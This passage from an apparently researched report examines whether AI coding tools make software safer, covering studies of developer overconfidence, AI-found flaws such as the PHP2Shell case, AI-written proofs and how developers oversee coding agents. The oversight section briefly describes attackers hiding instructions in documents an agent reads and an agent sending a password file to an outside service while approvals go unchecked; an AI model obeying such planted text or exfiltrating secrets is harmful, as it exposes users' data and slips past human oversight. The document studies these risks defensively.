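None of the engineers did so in their first prompt either, according to the paper's main results, though a later passage gives the number who did not as 12 of 14. They had discussed the subject in an interview minutes earlier, and some had named the relevant vulnerabilities. Only two noticed a security problem that wasn't mentioned in the task. One, with about a year and a half of professional experience, saw that the profile code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's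 profile. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a type of attack that he admitted he hadn't thought of.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI leads developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. That fits what they saw, but they didn't watch anyone work without AI, and a developer writing the same profile page by hand might also have forgotten the check. The engineers were also unpaid volunteers working on code nobody would use, and one who was satisfied with his result said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be".

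Most of the agents that Wu and colleagues retested wrote more secure code after a one-sentence reminder about security. Leaving security out of a prompt therefore matters, because most of these agents did not fully take care of it unasked.

### How to measure overconfidence

A high self-rating isn't overconfidence if the code deserves it. Nor does a rise in confidence show a problem if security rises equally. With the self-rating and the test score on the same scale, the calculation is:

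**overconfidence = self-rated security − measured security**

Jost and colleagues published the averages needed for this calculation. Participants rated the security of their own solutions on what appears to be a seven-point scale, and the researchers scored the solutions from 0 to 5. If the lowest value on each scale counts as 0% and the highest as 100%, the average self-rating of 5.23 in the group without AI becomes (5.23 − 1) ÷ 6, or 70.5%, and the group's average score of 1.81 becomes 1.81 ÷ 5, or 36.2%.

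| Group | Self-rated security | Measured security | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70.5% | 36.2% | 34.3 points |
| Free Gemini | 73.5% | 41.4% | 32.1 points |
| Paid Gemini | 74.7% | 45.2% | 29.5 points |

By this measure, developers were very overconfident without AI and slightly less so with it. Those with paid Gemini rated their code a little higher than those without AI did, but their scores were higher by a larger margin. The difference in overconfidence between the groups is small enough to be due to chance.

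The gap between self-ratings and scores also depends on what the researchers chose to test. If they had scored only password storage and SQL injection, the group without AI would have averaged 69%, almost matching its self-rating. The two Gemini groups would have averaged 88% and 83% and seemed underconfident. A developer who has carefully protected the passwords and the database may rate the whole program highly without having heard of cross-site request forgery.

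Another method avoids converting scales. A researcher can take only the insecure programs and count how many of their authors called them secure. The study by Mousavi and colleagues suits this method, because every program they evaluated had a flaw. After each task, developers said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

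| Task | Agreed, with Copilot | Agreed, without | Disagreed, with Copilot | Disagreed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Access to Gmail | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Both | 31 of 44 | 31 of 44 | 3 of 44 | 8 of 44 |

About 70% wrongly believed they had solved the task securely, and the share was exactly the same with and without Copilot. The rest were neutral or disagreed. Fewer people with Copilot said their code was insecure, but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect.

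The Gmail figures include people whose programs didn't work, which gave them an obvious reason to doubt their code. This could explain why people without Copilot were less confident on that task, where most programs failed, but not on the connection task, where everyone succeeded. If so, Copilot raised confidence in security by getting the program to run, which is weak evidence that the program is secure.

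Average ratings don't show whether the developers who doubt their code are the ones whose code is insecure. That matters to a company that lets developers decide which changes need a security review. In the experiment by Asare and colleagues, participants' ratings of their sign-in code showed no clear relationship to its security. A reviewer who looked only at the code participants doubted could therefore have missed much of the least secure code.

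### Whether AI raises confidence

The best evidence that AI makes people more overconfident still comes from Perry and colleagues. On all five tasks, people with the AI assistant rated their answers more secure, on average, than people without it did, but on four of the five their answers were actually less secure. On those four tasks, the finding of greater overconfidence doesn't depend on how a researcher converts between the confidence and security scales.

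Among people who wrote insecure encryption code, those with the assistant rated their code's security at 3.5 on average, and those without it gave an average of 2.0. This striking comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers classed only two answers from people without the assistant as insecure. If the comparison excludes partially secure answers, the 2.0 is the average of only two ratings.

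The people who trusted the assistant most tended to have the worst results. On the task about the permitted folder, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the AI to write secure code at 4.0, and people with secure answers rated it at 1.5. Trust may have led some people to accept bad code, or people who knew the right answer may have seen the assistant get it wrong and trusted it less.

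The 2026 experiments suggest that most of the overconfidence exists without AI. Developers without Gemini rated their programs well above the middle of the scale, although the average program had three of the five flaws. Similarly, in Oh and colleagues' survey, more than 80% of respondents said they had some experience in computer security, but only 8% found the vulnerable line in both of two short pieces of code. Saying they had some experience isn't a claim to be good at finding flaws, but that experience could easily make people think they are.

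AI may change the basis of people's confidence even where it doesn't change how confident they are. One developer in the Gemini study trusted the tool because he didn't know enough about security to tell whether its code was insecure. Another reasoned that the paid version "must generate good code, right?" On average, though, users rated their trust in Gemini at about 4.8 out of 7 overall but only about 4.1 for writing secure code. They rated the security of their own finished programs at about 5.4. The questions were worded differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that developers believed their checking and editing had made up for the tool's weaknesses.

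### Why the studies disagree

The seven studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | AI tool | People who wrote code | Did the researchers stress security? | Security with AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | Early Codex | 58, nearly all students | They described a study of code writing | Severe bugs at most 10% more frequent | Not reported |
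| Perry and colleagues | Later Codex | 47, mostly students | They called the tasks security-related | Lower on four of five tasks | Higher |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot | 25, mostly students | Yes | No significant difference | Higher on the harder task |
| Oh and colleagues | Model trained to give bad advice | 30 professionals | No | Lower, except on SQL injection | Not compared |
| Jost and colleagues | Free and paid Gemini | 159, mostly working developers | Yes | Slightly higher, not significant | Almost the same |
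| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4o | 44 professionals | Yes | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Bappy and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 professionals | Only in the interview | No comparison group | No comparison group |

Better models are a good explanation for some of the change since 2023. The clearest evidence is SQL injection, which two of the experiments measured in the same way, as a share of each group. With Codex, 36% of answers were vulnerable to it, compared with either 7% or 21% without AI (the paper's text and table give different figures). With Gemini, the flaw was less common than without AI. Codex often introduced the flaw itself, while newer models usually avoid it. The tasks and participants also differed, so the model may not be the whole reason.

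Even the newer experiments used tools that are now old, such as the paid version of Gemini, which Google launched in 2024, and GPT-4o, which is about the same age. Nobody in these studies used a coding agent from late 2026, and those agents write more secure code than their predecessors on at least some benchmarks. The effect on developers' work could now be better than these experiments found, or worse if developers read less of what an agent writes.

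By choosing different tasks, a researcher could find that an AI assistant harms security, improves it or makes no difference, even with the same model and the same group of developers. The assistant does harm when it gets something wrong that people would have known or looked up, as with the folder task in 2023. It helps when it supplies something that people don't know, as Gemini often did with password storage. It makes no difference when the assistant and the people both leave out the same protection, as happened with the certificate check.

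Small samples make it hard to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose 30% of developers write a secure answer without AI and 20% with it. A study that gives each person one task would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. All of these studies were much smaller. Setting several tasks or scoring several flaws helps, but a finding of "no significant difference" in a study of this size doesn't rule out that AI is moderately helpful or moderately harmful. Only Sandoval and colleagues tested whether they could rule out an increase in bugs beyond a stated limit, and only for one program in one language.

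Telling people that security counts probably makes them more careful, with or without AI. The three experiments that did so most explicitly, by Asare, Jost and Mousavi and their colleagues, all found no significant difference between the groups. Ordinary work seldom comes with such a reminder. A manager who asks for a page where users can update their profiles expects it to be secure but may not say so. If developers pass the request to an AI tool unchanged, as the engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study did, the tool gets no reminder either. None of the experiments varied both the reminder and access to AI, so they don't show whether access to AI makes a difference when nobody mentions security.

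## Where AI does lower risk

The best evidence that AI makes software safer comes from using it to find and repair flaws in existing code. Code that AI writes without independent checks has a much weaker record. In 2026, audits with AI models uncovered two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and AI-written proofs ruled out certain memory errors in other software. In both cases, people could confirm the result without trusting the model.

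### How AI finds a vulnerability

An AI system starts by searching code for a place where something could go wrong. Suppose a program opens image files. Each file records the length of its title, and the program copies that many characters into a space that holds 256. A model may detect that the program never checks the length against this limit, and flag the possibility that a longer title would overwrite neighbouring memory.

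The system tests this guess by creating a file with a 300-character title and opening it while a sanitizer checks for memory errors. If the sanitizer reports one, the file is what researchers call a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that demonstrates the flaw. Otherwise, the system can try a different file or drop the idea. It sends a confirmed case to a maintainer (someone who looks after the project), who can open the same file and see the same error.

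The system can also write a repair, or *patch*, and test it in a similar way, by checking that the program now rejects the long title and still opens ordinary images. A patch that passes both tests can still be incomplete, for instance if the program has the same flaw in how it reads the file's author field.

Memory errors suit this method because a sanitizer can detect them regardless of what the program is for. It would not detect a web page that shows customers other people's invoices, because that bug causes no memory error.

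### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such systems in its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams had to find and patch flaws in real open-source projects without human help. Experts had planted most of the flaws. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, explained that the scoring rewarded speed and accuracy as well as proofs of vulnerability and correct patches. The organisers also checked the patches by hand afterwards, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on an AI repair system.

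The teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. The published success rates differ because the organisers have used two totals:

| Compared with | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| 63 challenges | 86% | 68% |
| 70 planted flaws | 77% | 61% |
| 54 flaws that teams found | | 80% |

The first row matches the counts in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, and the second comes from the organisers' slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA described the 68% as the share of *identified* flaws that teams patched, but they patched 43 of the 54 identified flaws, which is 80%. So once a system had found a flaw, one of the teams could usually repair it.

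These totals combine the results of all seven teams, so a company that used a single system should expect to find fewer flaws. They also don't show how many reports were wrong. A system could find 86% of the flaws but also report thousands of false alarms, so the scoring rewarded accuracy.

In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found only 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, reports that the format differed substantially between the two rounds, so some of the improvement may reflect changes to the contest.

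The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. Teams supplied patches for 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws, so people still had to repair the C code. Maintainers had found and patched one of the six C flaws in parallel.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but a task could be as small as proving that one flaw existed. Computing and AI models cost $359,000 in total, or about $6,650 for each of the 54 planted flaws. The per-flaw figure overstates the cost of running one system, since seven teams searched the same code, but it leaves out the salaries of the people who built the systems.

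### From the contest to everyday software

After the final, DARPA offered the teams bonuses to look for flaws in important software and work with its maintainers. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that all seven teams published their code, but other people had trouble using it because it depended on a cloud setup that no longer existed. They adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects. *SoK* (2026), a joint study of the contest by several teams and organisations, also describes a gap between what the techniques can do and how reliably whole systems work.

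Google's AI agent Big Sleep has also found vulnerabilities outside a contest. In August 2025 Google announced 20 of them, mostly in open-source software such as the video tool FFmpeg and the image tool ImageMagick. The agent found and reproduced each one without human help, but an expert checked every report before Google sent it to maintainers. We can't tell from the 20 confirmed cases how many others the expert rejected. A month earlier, Google had said that Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. If that is correct, the agent helped close a real route of attack, which is stronger evidence of lower risk than a count of bugs.

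### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. Either could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. In the first, if a request reached PHP's per-request memory limit at a particular point, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. The second could make PHP use memory that belonged to an earlier visitor's request.

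#### What AI contributed

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer had seen the first signs of the memory-limit problem two years earlier, in 2024, while fixing something else that a security audit had found. That audit took two months and relied on manual review and testing, with a limited budget, according to the foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

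In 2024, nobody could show that an attacker could exploit the problem. The maintainers considered several fixes, but each risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. They made decisions by consensus and had few people who knew that part of PHP, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

The security firm Calif began a new audit with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server through the memory-limit flaw. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. The repair then became the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation.

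AI helped people prove that a known worry, the memory-limit problem, was a critical vulnerability, and the proof changed what the maintainers did. The audit is weaker evidence of how AI compares with human reviewers, because Calif's researcher was an expert working with a model and the earlier auditors had a different task. The foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, yet it credits the August reports with revealing the full impact, so one AI scan isn't enough to conclude that nothing serious remains.

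#### The race to repair

The repair still took 71 days. In May the PHP Foundation had used a grant to set up a team for this kind of work (PHP Foundation, 2026), and it hired more people in July and September. The foundation says several people could not have worked on the flaws full time without the grant.

The companies involved kept the flaws secret because they feared that AI models could quickly turn the details into an attack, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). The flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported that officials from the US to Japan told organisations to update or consider going offline, and that parts of Wikipedia went offline. Banks in Japan did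 too, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

Amazon dated the first attempts to exploit the PHP bug to 17 October, before the leak, which would mean that someone outside the repair effort already knew something about it. But dozens of experts said that no attempt had succeeded by 23 October, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Many of the attack programs in circulation worked only in a laboratory, because ordinary servers use address space layout randomisation, a defence that moves data around in memory so that attackers can't predict where it is. The security company VulnCheck did find a way past that defence, so the protection was only temporary.

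The monitoring company GreyNoise saw the first successful attack on 28 October. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that one attacker broke into the company's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers twice, among more than 209,000 attempts. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) described a wave of mass hacks as "largely averted". That is closer to the evidence than *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), which on 4 November described an exploit that "ravages servers".

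Rapid updating was probably not the main reason for the early calm. Greig reported that on 22 October more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services still ran affected versions and only about one million ran a fixed release. Some systems receive a fix without changing their version number, so the number at risk may have been lower. Even so, attackers seem to have had many targets but no reliable way to attack them.

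By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle this, because nobody knew on 21 October how long a reliable attack would take to build. The fixes didn't end the danger either. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that could let attackers run code on a server, this time by interrupting PHP as it replaced the data it keeps about a visitor.

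### Proofs that cover every input

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show what a program does with every input of a stated kind, whereas a test shows only what it does with the inputs somebody tried. In the image program example, a tester might try titles of 10, 256 and 300 characters. A proof would show that the program copies a title only after checking that its length is at most 256, so no title can overflow the space.

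An AI model can write such a proof without anyone having to trust the model, because a separate program, the *proof checker*, examines each step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. The model's mistakes waste time, but a sound checker won't accept a false proof.

Formal verification has been difficult because it takes so much labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic also reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof. Those fixes are a benefit in themselves, since a failed proof can lead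 to a flaw that no test has triggered.

The number 123 counts libraries about which Claude proved something, and it would be a mistake to read it as 123 libraries without vulnerabilities. One result, for a library for RISC-V computer chips, shows how specific the guarantees are:

| What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Test programs built from the library | Other programs that use the library differently |
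| Programs that do one thing at a time (single-threaded) | Errors that arise when several parts run at once |
| Every input up to a set size | Larger inputs |
| Crashes caused by memory errors | Other flaws, such as a missing permission check |

Within those limits, the guarantee is much stronger than a clean test result, but it doesn't cover anything outside them. To rule out the invoice flaw, for instance, somebody would have to state the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, then prove that the program follows it. If they forgot that accountants also need access, the proof could be valid and the program still wrong. Proofs also normally assume that the hardware and some of the underlying software work as described.

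Replacing a tested library with a verified one lowers the risk of the flaws that the proof covers. A manager who then cancels all security testing gives up protection against other flaws.

### Checks and repairs

All the successes so far had a way to catch the model's mistakes. DARPA's contest used an input that made the program fail, and Anthropic's project used a proof checker. For PHP, people reproduced the attack. Agreement from a second AI model is a weaker check, because both models may miss the same mistakes.

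Finding a flaw lowers risk only once someone fixes it and users install the fix. PHP had too few maintainers even before AI-assisted research increased the number of reports. From July to mid-October 2026, they published 15 CVE records and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Every report took up someone's time, but the count isn't a false-alarm rate for AI, since people also send bad reports and a duplicate can describe a real flaw. OpenAI's August report, for instance, described the same problem as Calif's.

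AI also helps PHP's team group and check reports, while people make each decision and work on each patch. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, after the PHP case, OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan for handling AI-found flaws. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That could prevent some leaks, but it doesn't provide the people to write the patches.

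### When attackers have the same tools

Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and a published fix can show them where to look. OpenAI said of the PHP flaws that the same capabilities could help attackers develop exploits quickly. Whether defenders still gain from looking for flaws depends on how likely attackers are to find them on their own and how many servers are still unpatched once an attack works.

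Suppose 1,000 servers share an unknown flaw, and attackers who find it can break into every server that still has it. With invented numbers for one year:

| | Without AI | With AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers find the flaw themselves | 10% | 30% |
| Average number of servers lost if defenders don't look | 100 | 300 |
| Share not yet updated when an attack works | 5% | 20% |
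| Servers lost if defenders find the flaw and publish a fix | 50 | 200 |

When both sides have AI, looking for the flaw saves an average of 100 servers, twice as many as before, so the defenders are right to use it. But they still lose 200 servers, compared with 50 when neither side had AI. A company can therefore lower its risk by adopting an AI scanner even though AI has made the world more dangerous. Its manager may see attacks rise and wrongly conclude that the scanner doesn't work.

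Publishing a fix can also increase losses at first. If attackers had only a 2% chance of finding the flaw themselves, leaving it unfixed would lead to an expected loss of 20 servers in the first year, fewer than the 50 lost after a fix. But an unfixed flaw can still be exploited in later years, and the chance that someone finds it grows as models improve.

In the PHP case, that chance was probably well above 2%. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same root cause within two weeks, so a capable attacker with similar tools might well have found it too. The defenders had one advantage, because OpenAI restricts its cybersecurity models and gave PHP's auditors access through a special programme. That advantage lasts only until attackers obtain comparable models, and it helps little if defenders delay the fix by arguing over which patch to use.

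### The cost of ignoring a good tool

Missing real security flaws can be worse than having to check false alarms in AI-generated reports. Security researchers have still had reason to be sceptical of these reports because, as Sabin noted, many turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms.

Suppose a company's ordinary review misses 50 flaws a year, and an AI reviewer would catch 20 of them while raising 80 false alarms. If each of the 100 warnings takes half an hour to check, the team spends 50 hours, or two and a half hours per real flaw. At $100 an hour, that is $250 per flaw, a good price if any of the 20 could expose customers' data. All 50 flaws reach users if the team turns the tool off, and 40 do if developers keep it on but dismiss half of its correct warnings. In the second case, the company may decide that the tool was never much use.

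The team can avoid this loss without trusting the tool more. It can ask the tool for an input that triggers each proposed flaw and have a program run that input before a person reads the report. Many false alarms then take almost no time to rule out, and developers have less reason to dismiss the warnings that remain.

However, discarding every report that lacks a working attack could leave real flaws unfixed. In 2024, PHP's maintainers had a correct warning about a flaw from one of their own developers but no proof that anyone could exploit it, and the flaw stayed open for two more years.

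## How the expectation affects review, purchasing and oversight

Someone who expects AI to make software safer may review AI-written code less closely, let agents act without approval, or buy a tool without trying it first. These practices are common, but they also save time and money, so people who distrust AI have reasons to adopt them too. Few studies have recorded both what people believe and how much pressure they are under, so it is hard to say how much weak oversight comes from the belief that AI reduces risk.

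### More code for the same reviewers

Developers usually submit code as a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits that a colleague can read before someone merges them into the project. Suppose five reviewers each spend five hours a week on review, and the team submits 50 pull requests a week of 100 lines each. The reviewers have 30 minutes for each one. If AI doubles the number of pull requests and lengthens each to 150 lines, they have 15 minutes for each, or 10 minutes per 100 lines. They would need three times as many hours to read as closely as before.

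At Spotify, the number of merged changes per month more than doubled as developers used AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The extra code led the company to increase oversight. It reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to undo a release. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros AI, gives a similar increase of 98% in merged pull requests, based on Faros AI's own records of developers' activity, but found no improvement in how organisations delivered software.

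In a 2026 survey by the software company Atlassian, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Leaders with that experience probably expect AI code to need checking, but they may still have no one available to do it.

#### What reviewers skip

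Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied how practitioners explain the effects of AI on review. They sampled 3,100 articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, had a language model label the claims, and worked out by hand how the claimed causes and effects were related.

Practitioners described two main reasons why review becomes shallower. Reviewers with too many pull requests start to skim, and clean, conventional code makes reviewers less suspicious. Only the second depends on what reviewers believe about the code, since a reviewer with only 15 minutes to read it has to skim even if they think agents write terrible code.

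Reviewers of AI code also often lack an explanation of what the code is meant to do. A reviewer can ask a colleague why the colleague's code works as it does, but when an agent wrote the code, perhaps nobody knows, and the reviewer has to work out its purpose by reading it. A reviewer who doesn't know which staff may see a customer's invoices can read every line of the invoice page's code without noticing that too many people can open the page.

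Some practitioners reported that they instead distrusted AI code and read it line by line. They found more problems and took longer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a team's expertise and how it organises the work determine whether review gets better or worse with AI.

These are opinions, and a sample of 3,100 doesn't make them more accurate. Companies that sell review tools wrote some of the articles, and AI may have written others. The study is useful for distinguishing explanations that people often conflate, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test any of them.

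#### What the GitHub record shows

The same researchers examined the history of public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. If growing trust in agents had been making people on these projects careless, the share should have risen.

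Yu and colleagues, whose study Agarwal's team cites, found that individual reviewers of agents' work approved more and commented less over time. Both results could be right, because a project might start sending every pull request from an agent to a reviewer while each reviewer gradually pays less attention.

Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code only if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written pull requests. If the developer counts as the author, agents' code gets less independent review. For security, it is more sensible to count the developer as the author, because a developer who forgot to ask for a permission check will probably also forget to look for it.

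### When passing tests stand in for security

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers had adopted four shortcuts for reviewing an agent's work:

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
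| Reading the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent may not have followed the plan |
| Taking passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests may not cover an attack |
| Glancing over the changes and the agent's summary | A missing check leaves nothing to see |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar technology | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

One participant argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured every requirement. That is right in principle, but the tests would have to include everything an attacker must not be able to do. An agent often writes both the code and the tests. If nobody has told it that customers may see only their own invoices, it may leave that rule out of both, and every test will still pass.

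The developers mostly said they took these shortcuts to save effort. One said he couldn't watch and criticise every step if he had to move fast, and another found test results easier to review than code. Many were also more careful when the stakes were higher. A developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Trusting an agent on unfamiliar technology looks more like overtrust, but the developers had few alternatives. One shipped a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and thought they "looked legit". He may have trusted the agent because he couldn't judge its work, rather than because he thought highly of it.

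Most participants in these interviews worked at well-funded companies, where the price of using agents hardly affected how participants supervised them. They still took shortcuts, so a tight budget for AI tools can't be the only reason for shortcuts in this group. The interviews can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of misplaced faith in tests, because a developer in a hurry has a motive to believe that a quick check is enough.

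Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Only 38% relied on automated tests to review agents' code, while 63% compared the code with the requirements and 56% went through the changed lines. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code that agents produce.

### How an agent asks for permission

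A coding agent asked to repair a program that no longer starts may try to read the settings file, download a library and delete some old data. Many agents pause before such steps and show a *permission prompt*, which describes the proposed action and lets the developer approve or reject it. Developers can often also approve a whole category of actions in advance. Under *automatic approval*, the agent proceeds without asking.

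Code review can't replace these prompts, because an action may leave no trace in the finished code. If the settings file contains a password and the agent sends the file to an outside service, a reviewer who later reads the repaired program will see nothing wrong. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the prompt may be a person's last chance to stop the agent from following them.

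But reading every prompt takes a lot of time. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, one request in 2,000 is dangerous, and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. The developer spends 33 minutes a day on prompts and meets a dangerous one about once every 20 working days, so catching each one takes about 11 hours of reading. That time is well spent if the agent could delete a customer database. If the agent works on a copy that the developer can restore in a minute, approving everything is sensible, even for someone who thinks the agent is unreliable.

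The number of prompts matters as much as the developer's attitude. If the agent prompted the developer about only the five riskiest actions each day, and these always included the dangerous one, the same protection would take 33 minutes instead of 11 hours.

#### Careful reviewers and careful approvers

Wu and Wermke's team asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, from running destructive commands to reading passwords and other secrets. These are the shares who often did so for at least one type:

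| Group | Often approved without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 64% |
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 61% |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents | 70% |
| Knew of no such problem | 43% |

Most people who reviewed code carefully did not consistently review the agent's actions carefully before approving them. This measure is strict, because someone who studied every command but routinely let the agent use the internet would count among the 61%. The share of respondents who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The researchers call this a habit rather than a mistake, since closely reviewing a familiar, harmless action may waste time.

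The gap between 61% and 67% could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with careful reviewers having anywhere from less than half the odds of approving without close review to about 40% higher odds, compared with other developers. The survey shows that the two kinds of care often don't go together, but not that they are unrelated. For instance, developers who went through the changed lines of code were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look.

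Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and the researchers found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Some of them may have blocked the dangerous actions in advance and had only harmless ones left to approve. The survey included questions about restricting access but not about lists of pre-approved actions, so its results can't show whether this happened.

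#### Knowing the risks

Among people who knew of problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is evidence against overtrust being the main reason for careless approval, because knowing of problems should then have made people more careful. Developers who were more concerned about security were more likely to remove sensitive details from their requests, but not clearly more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

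One possible explanation is that experienced users supervise agents differently. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions, which the researchers cite, experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A developer who watches the agent work may not need to study each prompt. In the survey, 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when necessary.

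Such watching is probably not thorough. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier rarely followed an agent's work as it happened, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Only 20% of respondents to the 2026 survey logged or audited what their agents had done, so most had no routine way to discover an action they had missed.

These answers all come from volunteers describing their own habits. The researchers rejected nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions because they were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise doubtful. The results show which habits go together more reliably than they show how common each habit is among developers in general.

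### What executives believe and what their organisations do

Executives seem to worry less about AI coding tools than the people who deal with security flaws do. For its 2024 report *Secure Adoption in the GenAI Era*, Snyk surveyed 406 people in three groups: executives in charge of technology or security, developers and engineers, and security staff.

| Answer | Executives | Developers | Security staff |
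|---|---|---|---|
| AI coding tools are "not risky at all" for the organisation | 19.4% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| The organisation is "extremely ready" for them | 40.3% | 22.4% | 26% |

Executives were almost five times as likely as security staff to see no risk, and just over twice as likely as developers. Still, four in five executives saw some risk, and 29.8% called the tools very risky or worse, not far below the 38.3% of security staff. Executives who answered "not risky at all" may have thought that AI made no difference to risk, rather than that it made things safer.

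Executives may be more optimistic partly because they rarely see the flaws, as Snyk suggests. But security chiefs, whose job includes finding out about flaws, were about as confident in their organisations' readiness as technology chiefs. Snyk attributes this to pressure to adopt the tools quickly, which 32.5% of executives called critical. If that is right, the decision to adopt AI may partly explain the belief that the organisation is ready, because an executive who has to introduce AI by the end of the quarter has an incentive to reach that conclusion.

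#### Skipping the trial

Fewer than 20% of respondents in any of the three groups said that their organisation had run a *proof of concept*, a small trial, before adopting AI coding tools. Organisations were about three times as likely to take other steps, such as a security review or staff training. Most added security checks or tools, but more than a third didn't, and only 44.8% of respondents said that most of their organisation's developers had received training.

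About 58% of respondents named security fears as a barrier to adoption, so misplaced confidence is a poor explanation for the missing trials. Snyk suggests that trials may have been skipped because developers could already get the tools through their code editors and online accounts. Half the team might have been using a tool for months before a manager considered a trial.

Snyk published the answers only by job, so they don't show whether the organisations of people who saw no risk acted differently from those of people who saw a great deal. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because an organisation might have become confident after running a trial that went well.

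A trial also helps only if it tests security, and not just how fast developers finish.

#### Tools that nobody bought

Employees can bypass purchasing checks. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy or water services. Leaders at 26 of them reported that staff used AI tools without approval. The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early.

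People using unapproved AI mostly used public chatbots in ordinary ways. The researchers found no major incidents and no case where AI controlled anything safety-critical. But an organisation can't assess a tool it doesn't know about, and some of these users were administrators with special access to its systems.

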